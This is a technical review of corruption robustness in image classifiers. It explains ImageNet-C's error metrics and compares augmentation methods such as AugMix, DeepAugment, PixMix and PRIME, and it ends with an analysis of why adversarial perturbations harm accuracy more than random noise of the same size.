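CE(c) = 100 × [ sum over s of E(s,c) ] / [ sum over s of A(s,c) ]

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. A CE of 80 means that the model makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet on that corruption. The division is there because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 92.3% on impulse noise but only 56.5% on brightness.

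For ResNet-50, the published CE values are:

| Group | CE values | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80, 82, 83 | 245 |
| Blur | 75, 89, 78, 80 | 322 |
| Weather | 78, 75, 66, 57 | 276 |
| Digital | 71, 85, 77, 77 | 310 |

The 15 CEs total 1,153, for a mean of 76.9. The official mCE is 76.7 because the printed values are rounded. A CE can also be converted back to an error rate. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, so ResNet-50, with a CE of 80, misclassifies about 71%.

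A model can lower its mCE simply by making fewer errors on all images, clean ones included. Relative mCE is meant to separate this from robustness by counting only the rise above clean error:

relative CE(c) = 100 × [ sum over s of ( E(s,c) − E(clean) ) ] / [ sum over s of ( A(s,c) − A(clean) ) ]

The printed formula can be read as subtracting the clean error either once or at every severity, but only subtracting it at every severity reproduces the published values. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to about 71%, or 47 points, and AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, or 45 points. The ratio of the two increases is 104%, which matches the published value.

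The two scores can move in opposite directions. In this invented example there are two corruptions, and all error rates are averages over the severities:

| Model | Clean error | Error in noise | Error in fog | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Old model | 30% | 70% | 50% | 85.4 | 100 |
| New model | 20% | 64% | 45% | 77.5 | 117.5 |

The new model makes fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images, so its mCE is better. But its relative mCE is worse, because noise adds 44 points of error instead of 40 and fog adds 25 instead of 20. The new model is still the better choice for a real camera. Like prediction stability, relative mCE can mislead on its own, because the classifier that always returns "cat" gets a perfect score of 0 despite an mCE of about 129.

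Both scores are still in use, for example in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025).

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P turns each validation image into ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before. In the translation sequence, for example, the image shifts sideways one pixel per frame.

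The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

FP = average over sequences and frames j of P( f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) )

In noise sequences, each frame is compared with the clean first frame because the frames do not build on one another. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations.

When an image changes gradually in scale, ResNet-18 changes its prediction between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or between four and five times over 30 steps. Dividing that 15.6% by AlexNet's 23.53% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. Even ResNet-50 changes its prediction at about one in twenty steps when the image shifts by one pixel per step.

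### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. "BN" stands for batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations inside a network during training.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
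| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105. On average, corruptions raised AlexNet's error rate by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better clean accuracy explains most of the progress and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed". They also call these supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman", a claim based on earlier experiments with people rather than on a human score for ImageNet-C.

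I would not read much into ResNet-50 scoring five points worse than AlexNet. The gap comes from elastic distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132). Its values for the other 13 corruptions average 99.8, so the finding that relative robustness hardly changed holds without those two.

Stability improved much more, and the models rank differently on it than on mCE. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but changes its predictions less often. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less stable. This is true on their second measure, which tracks how much the ranking of the five most likely labels changes, but the mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9% to 65.1%.

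### Attempts to improve the scores

The same paper tries a number of remedies. Histogram equalisation, which redistributes brightness values so that faint differences become clearer, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. The authors used a version that works region by region with a cap on the added contrast, and fine-tuned the network for five epochs on the processed images. Changing the architecture did more:

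| Network or method | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNet-50 with histogram equalisation | 23.6 | 74.5 | – |
| Multigrid network | 24.6 | 73.3 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Multigrid networks process an image at several resolutions in every layer, which seems to make them less sensitive to pixel noise. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine more features than a ResNet does. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE. So the flat relative mCE from AlexNet to ResNet-50 did not extend to all convolutional networks, including some already available in 2018.

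Training ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and copies of them repainted in the style of artworks lowered its mCE to 69.3. AugMix, another way of altering the training images, reached 65.3 soon afterwards.

Several plausible ideas for reducing corruption error failed. Denoising images before classification raised mCE to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise. Smaller networks did worse than larger ones of similar accuracy. Stability training, which penalises a network for responding differently to a clean image and a noisy copy, gave a higher mCE than ordinary training at every setting tested.

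Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks, but it still cut label changes by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

### What the scores depend on

AlexNet's errors set the weight of each corruption. If a model's error on brightness falls by ten points, its CE there falls by 17.7, but the same improvement on impulse noise lowers its CE by only 10.8. The effect is larger for relative CE, which divides by the rise in AlexNet's error. That rise is only 17 points for JPEG compression, and this small denominator contributes a good deal to SqueezeNet's relative CE of 229 on JPEG. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model would do, which is true as long as everyone uses the same one, but another choice could change the ranking of models with different strengths.

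The severities have no common scale either. The code simply lists five settings for each corruption, apparently chosen by eye, and no rule makes severity 3 fog as harmful as severity 3 noise. Ford and colleagues' results for an Inception v3 network, which classifies 75.9% of clean images correctly, show how far apart they can be:

| Accuracy at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
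| Contrast | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| Fog | 67.3% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% |

Fog and low contrast are about equally harmful at severity 1, but at severity 5 the network still recognises half the foggy images and hardly any of the low-contrast ones. For elastic distortion, the severity levels may not even be in order of difficulty. In YAMLE's copy of the code, severity 2 can shift the corners of the image region by up to 20% of its width, while severity 3 can shift them by only 2% and uses finer local distortions instead. Some images at severity 5 may be too corrupted to have a correct label. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the target object is often no longer visible.

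File format turns out to matter more than one might expect. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the finished images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image in the download has JPEG compression on top of its main corruption. Ford and colleagues compared these files with the same corruptions applied in memory, without saving:

| Inception v3 on Gaussian noise | Applied in memory | Released JPEG files |
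|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training with noise gains 27 points when the corruptions are generated in memory, but fewer than four on the released files. The JPEG compression in those files slightly changes the noise, and the network had apparently adapted to the exact kind it saw in training. It is debatable whether this counts against the benchmark, since real cameras also save noisy pictures as JPEGs. But scores on corruptions generated in memory can't be compared with scores on the released files. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files are uncompressed.

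The training code also affects mCE. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a different codebase and got an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7. That gap is larger than the benefit of histogram equalisation, so small improvements are meaningful only when compared with a baseline trained with the same code.

### Synthetic corruptions and natural photographs

ImageNet-C's defocus blur and fog are also unrealistic because they ignore distance. The blur softens the whole image equally, whereas a real lens blurs objects according to their distance, and the fog does not thicken with distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) corrects this by using the geometry of the scene. Its ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, relies on a neural network to estimate the depth of each pixel because ImageNet has no depth measurements. The program can then blur only the background or foreground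 and make distant objects foggier. ImageNet-C-bar (2021) uses two-dimensional corruptions, as ImageNet-C does, but chooses ones unlike the original 15.

Even with more realistic simulation, a good score may not predict accuracy on unaltered photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet models. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built from new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Models are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet, but for models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

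Taori and colleagues therefore count only what lies above this trend. If β(a) is the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy a, then

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − β(clean accuracy)

Effective robustness serves the same purpose as relative mCE, but it compares a model with the trend across 78 ordinary models rather than with AlexNet alone. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Many methods that helped on synthetic images did not help on the new photographs. The main exception was training on far more data, which helped a little, though not always.

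ImageNetV2 is a demanding test of such a benefit, though, because its photographs are not blurred or foggy and resistance to blur has no obvious reason to help. How much natural shift it contains is also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of the 11 to 14 point drop to statistical bias in how the photographs were selected, and puts the remainder at 3.6 points.

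"The Many Faces of Robustness" tests shifts closer to ImageNet-C. It introduces Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 trained in different ways. DeepAugment creates training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network with deliberately damaged weights.

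| Training | ImageNet-C blurs | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| With speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| With artwork styles | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial | 74% | 71.6% | 68.6% |

The order is the same for synthetic and real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong to me. DeepAugment reduces error by ten points on synthetic blur but only 4.5 on real blur, and they had no comparable photographs with natural noise, snow or fog. Still, the result refutes the idea that gains on synthetic images never carry over to real ones. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

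Other natural shifts showed no such benefit. On photographs of shopfronts, a ResNet-50 trained on North American images from 2019 had an error rate of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on French ones. With DeepAugment, the error rate on the French images was 59.1%. On pictures of clothing with a different viewpoint, zoom or degree of occlusion, no method improved accuracy much more than its gains on ordinary pictures would explain. An ImageNet-C score is therefore reasonable evidence of how a model will handle blurred photographs, but not of how it will handle photographs of French shopfronts.

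## AugMix and other data augmentation methods, from 2019

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training images. Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on, so one trained on blurred images could fail on other kinds of blur, or even on the same kind with different settings. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tried to prevent this by varying the alterations. It applies ordinary operations such as rotation in random combinations and blends the results, so the same alteration rarely appears twice. AugMix has since become a standard baseline, and many later methods change only one part of it.

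### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses nine operations. Five move pixels by rotating the image, or by shifting or shearing it along either axis. The other four change pixel values. Posterising reduces the number of brightness levels, solarising inverts the bright pixels, autocontrast stretches the values to the full range, and equalising spreads them more evenly over it.

For each training image x, the algorithm works as follows:

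1. Build three chains. Each applies one to three randomly chosen operations to x, one after another and at random strengths.
2. Draw three weights that add up to 1, and average the outputs of the chains, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with these weights. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1, which makes every combination equally likely.
3. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, also with parameters of 1, and blend the average with the original:

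x_augmix = m x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The table shows these steps applied to a greyscale image of four pixels in a row, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m = 0.6. Shifting fills the gap with black, solarising inverts values of 128 or more, and posterising rounds values down to a multiple of 64.

| Step | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | (100, 150, 200, 50) |
| Chain 1: shift right | (0, 100, 150, 200) |
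| Chain 2: solarise, then shift left | (105, 55, 50, 0) |
| Chain 3: posterise | (64, 128, 192, 0) |
| Weighted average of the chains | (44.3, 92.1, 128.4, 100) |
| Blend with the original | (77.7, 126.8, 171.4, 70) |

Chain 2 has made the image hard to recognise, since the pixel that was brightest is now one of the darkest. In the final blend, the four pixels return to their original order from darkest to brightest. Long chains often spoil an image, and blending lets AugMix use them without losing the content. On average, the original image makes up half of the result.

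The nine operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the augmentations that most improve clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues removed its contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, along with Cutout, which blanks out a square. They also used no noise or blur, so that ImageNet-C's corruptions would appear only in the test.

This separation is incomplete. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that posterised images look much like heavily compressed JPEGs. Blending altered copies of an image can also make it resemble a corruption that no single operation resembles. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one type of operation at a time, overlaying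 several altered copies as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations helped considerably, but colour operations did not. Several shifted copies of a picture look like motion blur when overlaid, even without a blur operation.

### The consistency loss

AugMix also changes what the network is trained to do. At each step the network classifies the original and two separately generated AugMix copies, which gives three sets of class probabilities, p, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

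L(p, y) + λ JS(p; p₁; p₂)

L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. If M is their average, then

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

where KL(p‖M) is the sum over classes of p ln(p/M).

Suppose there are two classes and the predictions are (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). Their average is (0.7, 0.3). The three KL terms are 0.0257, 0.0226 and 0, and the divergence is their mean, about 0.016 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one copy changed the predicted class, making the second prediction (0.2, 0.8), the divergence would be 0.147, about nine times as large. For three predictions it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10, so a single badly distorted copy can't dominate the training.

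Only the first term uses the correct label, so the altered copies train the network just to keep its answer the same. A classifier that returned "cat" for every image would satisfy the second term, but the first term rules that out.

Using two altered copies works better than using one, but a third adds little. Using two takes more memory because the original and both copies of every image have to pass through the network.

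### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10. With AugMix, the networks' mean error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. The best competing method, Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, reached 23.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix lowered the error from 55.6% to 38.3%. Clean error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

The networks also became better calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C shrank from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

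The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50. The last column shows results when the training data also included images repainted in the style of artworks. The rows for single corruptions show corruption error relative to AlexNet.

| | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMix and stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9% | 22.4% | 25.2% |
| mCE | 80.6 | 68.4 | 64.9 |
| Mean flip rate | 57.2% | 37.4% | 38.9% |
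| Contrast | 79 | 58 | 52 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 65 | 61 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 69 | 60 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 | 63 |
| Brightness | 65 | 58 | 59 |

The paper's text gives an mCE of 64.1 for the combination with stylised images, but the 15 values in its table average 64.9.

AugMix improved the score on all 15 corruptions. The largest gain was on contrast, where the actual error rate fell from about 67% to 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the contrast operation, but autocontrast and equalising also change contrast and may explain part of the gain. Scores on weather corruptions improved least, by about nine points on average, compared with 13 or 14 for the other groups.

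AugMix trained for 180 epochs, apparently longer than most of the methods in the comparison. AutoAugment, without the overlapping operations, trained for just as long and reached an mCE of 72.7, so longer training can't explain why AugMix's mCE was more than four points lower.

To find out which parts matter, the researchers added them step by step to a Wide ResNet:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
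|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains, without consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Of the nearly 16 points that AugMix gains on CIFAR-10-C, random variety accounts for about ten, blending for another four, and the consistency loss for two. More blending does not always help, since applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

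The gap between this baseline of 80.6 and the ImageNet-C paper's 76.7 is about a third of AugMix's gain, so the gain should be calculated from figures in the same paper. Rusak and colleagues also got a different figure for AugMix, measuring an mCE of 65 rather than 68.4 on the network that the AugMix team had released.

### DeepAugment and PixMix

AugMix can only rearrange and recolour what is already in the photograph. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in "The Many Faces of Robustness", distorts training photographs by passing them through two image-processing networks and randomly altering the networks as they run, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. One network, EDSR, normally enlarges pictures, and the other, CAE, compresses and reconstructs them. Each network produces one distorted copy of ImageNet, and the classifier trains on both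 copies and the originals.

DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, compared with 65.3 for AugMix. The two methods have different strengths:

| Corruption error | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 67 | 49 | 46 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 60 | 48 | 43 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 64 | 76 | 61 |
| All 15 (mCE) | 76.7 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.6 |

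The choice of image-processing network affects which corruptions improve. Training with only EDSR's pictures lowered the error on pixelation to 46, while CAE's lowered it only to 63. Although CAE's pictures come from a damaged compression network, training with them alone gave an error of 78 on JPEG compression, no better than ordinary training.

DeepAugment's image-processing network doesn't need to be trained. In a variant called Noise2Net, the network's weights are random and change with every batch, while the size and spacing of its convolution filters change at random with every epoch. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions, Noise2Net had an error rate of 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for the original DeepAugment.

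*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends photographs with unrelated pictures. These are 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images computed to activate a particular part of a network as strongly as possible. PixMix starts with the photograph or an altered copy of it. In up to four rounds, it then adds or multiplies in either another altered copy or one of the unrelated pictures. The result keeps the photograph's label.

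Augmenting training images with fractals and feature visualisations lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 78.2 to 65.8. AugMix reached 71.0 in the same comparison, but the researchers left out its consistency loss because of the memory it needs. They chose fractals and feature visualisations because these contain more organised structure than random squares or noise. On CIFAR-100-C, these pictures gave an error of 30.5%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary photographs from the internet and 36.2% for images made of random overlapping squares.

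PixMix's lead is larger on ImageNet-C-bar, the set of corruptions chosen to differ from the original 15. PixMix lowered the error rate there from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix lowered it to 56.5%. But some of those corruptions overlay a pattern on the image, and one of them, plasma noise, is a kind of fractal. Part of the lead may come from their similarity to the fractals and other patterns that PixMix mixes into training images.

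### AugMax and harder mixtures

AugMix draws its blending weights at random, so many of its images are easy for the network. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the random operations but chooses the weights to cause errors. In the four-pixel example, the chains would stay the same, but a few gradient steps would move the weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and the blending value (0.6) in the direction that most increases the classification loss. The network then trains on the resulting image.

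These images vary so much that Wang and colleagues also had to change how the network normalises its activations. They normalise half of the channels in each layer separately for every image, and the other half using batch statistics, which they compute separately for original and altered images.

With both changes, a ResNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 92.1%, from 89.1% with AugMix. A Wide ResNet gained less, going from 89.0% to 90.7%, and nearly half of that gain came from the new normalisation, since AugMix with the normalisation alone reached 89.7%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's mCE improved by only half a point, from 83.1 to 82.6, and its clean accuracy fell slightly. Each epoch of AugMax took 45% longer than one of AugMix, but ordinary adversarial training took about seven times as long as AugMax.

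Training on harder images can reduce accuracy on corrupted images. When the researchers chose the strengths of the operations adversarially as well, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C dropped to 38.7%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training.

### PRIME and resemblance to the test

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's method of blending chains of operations but replaces the operations with three families of random transformations: filters, which change the balance between fine detail and smooth areas; gentle warps; and colour changes. Each family is as random as possible within limits on strength and smoothness.

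On ImageNet, PRIME lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 57.5 without using a consistency loss, and to 51.3 when combined with DeepAugment. Its advantage over AugMix was much smaller on CIFAR-10-C, where PRIME's accuracy was 89.8% and AugMix's was 88.6%. AugMix's nine operations seem to be varied enough for small images but not for large ones.

Modas and colleagues tested the three families separately with a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes:

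| Transformations | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Filters | 64.1% | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% |
| Warps | 53.8% | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Colour | 59.9% | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% |
| All three | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

PRIME adds no noise to images, but its colour changes alone raised accuracy on noisy images by 40 percentage points. Its colour formula can map two nearly identical shades to quite different values, which makes a smooth sky look grainy. The network therefore effectively trains on something like noise, without breaking the rule against using the test corruptions.

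The researchers measured this resemblance by making 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs. For every ImageNet-C version of a photograph, they used the features of a separate network to find the most similar of its 100 altered versions. The average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, compared with 0.0254 for the unaltered photograph. Blending reduced the distance for both methods.

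Mintun and colleagues had already found that such distances predict errors. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions. In another test, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

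This suggests that AugMix may succeed largely by giving networks a wider range of distortions to memorise, rather than by stopping them from memorising distortions. A few training images that resemble fog may be enough to help with fog. Modas and colleagues instead take PRIME's short distances as a sign that its transformations cover more of the possible corruptions. They set the transformations' strengths by eye rather than by fitting them to ImageNet-C. Under either explanation we would expect a good ImageNet-C score, so only tests on dissimilar corruptions can distinguish them. Mintun and colleagues found that several augmentation methods did markedly worse on such corruptions, though some still did better than ordinary training.

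How close the altered images stay to the original photographs may also matter. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares AugMix, PixMix, DeepAugment and other methods, and finds that those producing at least some images close to the originals improved overall robustness. AugMix produces many such images, while a method that only restyled images produced none and did not improve overall robustness. Blending may therefore help by keeping altered images close to the originals as well as by imitating corruptions.

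PRIME lowered clean accuracy on the 100-class dataset from 88.0% to 85.9%. Modas and colleagues trained networks with weaker and stronger versions of the transformations. Up to a certain strength, accuracy on corrupted images rose while clean accuracy fell. Beyond that strength, both fell. On the full ImageNet, however, clean accuracy was slightly higher with PRIME than with ordinary training.

### Plain Gaussian noise

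Considering how elaborate these methods are, simple noise does surprisingly well. Rusak and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. Its mCE was 64, slightly better than AugMix's 65. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so they also calculated accuracy without the three noise types:

| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | Without noise types |
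|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

AugMix is better on the other 12 corruptions, but noise training still gains almost five points on them. Ford and colleagues had found much weaker effects with an Inception v3 network. They trained from scratch and added noise to every image, at strengths that varied from zero to a maximum. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean and used noise with a single standard deviation of 0.5, above the 0.38 used at ImageNet-C's highest severity.

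Using the benchmark's own five noise levels instead raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 58% to 67%, but lowered average accuracy on the 12 other corruptions from 47.1% to 45.2%. This fits the earlier finding about memorisation.

The last row of the table replaces Gaussian noise with noise from a small network that learns to cause as many errors as possible. This version lets neighbouring pixels vary together, which makes the noise look a little like snow. With stylised images added, it did slightly better than AugMix on the 12 other corruptions but lost more than three points of clean accuracy.

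The next table compares each method with ordinary training and AugMix, and the results in each row come from the same paper. All networks are ResNet-50s except in the AugMax row, which uses a ResNet-18.

| Method | mCE, ordinary | mCE, AugMix | mCE, new method | Clean error, ordinary to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 77 | 65 | 64 | 23.9% to 24.1% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 23.9% to 23.3% |
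| PixMix | 78.2 | 71.0 | 65.8 | 23.9% to 22.6% |
| PRIME | 76.7 | 65.3 | 57.5 | 23.9% to 23.0% |
| AugMax | 87.5 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 30.2% to 32.4% |

PixMix has a higher mCE than DeepAugment, but its baseline was also higher and it was compared with a weaker version of AugMix. PRIME has the largest lead over AugMix, nearly eight points, and takes only about 6% more training time. DeepAugment needs two trained image-processing networks before classifier training can start.

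### Transformers and pretrained models

All these results come from convolutional networks, most of them trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR. Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model instead, often a vision transformer. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning such a model can itself improve robustness substantially, so AugMix may add less robustness there.

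"The Many Faces of Robustness" tested both extra data and augmentation. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images lowered its mCE to 65.8, almost exactly what AugMix achieved without extra data. For a larger network, ResNeXt-101, pretraining on about a billion Instagram images lowered mCE from 66.7 to 51.7, while AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered it to 44.5. The Instagram model had a lower error rate on clean images, 17.8% against 20.1%. Augmentation could thus compete with pretraining on much more data on ImageNet-C, but these comparisons do not measure how much augmentation adds to a model that has already been pretrained on that data.

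Newer methods still use AugMix as a component. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and blending inside the network. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) names it as the top method for CIFAR corruptions on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a version of AugMix for X-ray images that replaces one of the two altered copies in the consistency loss with an adversarial example. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls data augmentation a dominant direction in corruption robustness.

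To find out whether AugMix helps a modern pretrained transformer, researchers would have to fine-tune the same model with and without it, then compare the two versions on corruptions that don't resemble AugMix's own operations. AugMix's continued use and its results on ResNets are not enough to tell.

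## Why robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to another

The size of a change to an image is a poor predictor of how much it harms a model's accuracy. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) changes every value by 10 steps out of 255, the usual L-infinity limit, its L2 norm reaches the maximum of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880. ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, or 20.4 steps, which gives an L2 norm of about 7,900, or slightly less after values are clipped to the range from 0 to 255. By this measure, the mildest noise is about twice as large as the largest permitted UAP.

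An adversarial pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for CaffeNet changed the predicted label for 85% of images, while random vectors with the same L2 norm changed only 10%.

### Why direction matters more than size

A linear classifier shows where the difference comes from. Suppose it computes a score s(x) = w·x + b from the d values of an image and changes its label when the score crosses zero. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

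w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_d δ_d

Only the part of δ that points along w affects the score. The rest can be as large as one likes without any effect.

With Gaussian noise, the terms of this sum are independent and mostly cancel out, as in the day-and-night example. The sum has variance σ²‖w‖², so the component of the noise along w has a standard deviation of σ, however many values the image has. The whole noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so the component along w is typically about 1/√d of that length, or 1/388 for a 224 by 224 color image.

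An attacker with an L-infinity limit ξ can give every δᵢ the same sign as wᵢ. All the terms then add up, and the score changes by ξ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The size of the advantage depends on how the classifier spreads its weights:

| Change to the image | L2 norm | Part along w |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 20.4 | 7,900 | about 20 |
| Pattern with limit 10, all weights equally large | 3,880 | 3,880 |
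| Pattern with limit 10, normally distributed weights | 3,880 | 3,100 |
| Pattern with limit 10, all weight on one value | 3,880 | 10 |

With equal weights, the adversarial pattern moves the classifier's score 190 times as far as typical noise does. The attacker has this advantage because the classifier adds up many small contributions. If it used only one value, typical noise would move the score farther than the pattern would.

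In a neural network, the harmful direction w differs from image to image, so a universal pattern can't match it perfectly on every image. The pattern can still fool the network on most images if their harmful directions have much in common, as they did in CaffeNet.

Ford and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet classifier labeled it "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would lie at a distance of 0.246 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attack found one at 0.189. The noise had a length of 31.4, about 166 times that distance.

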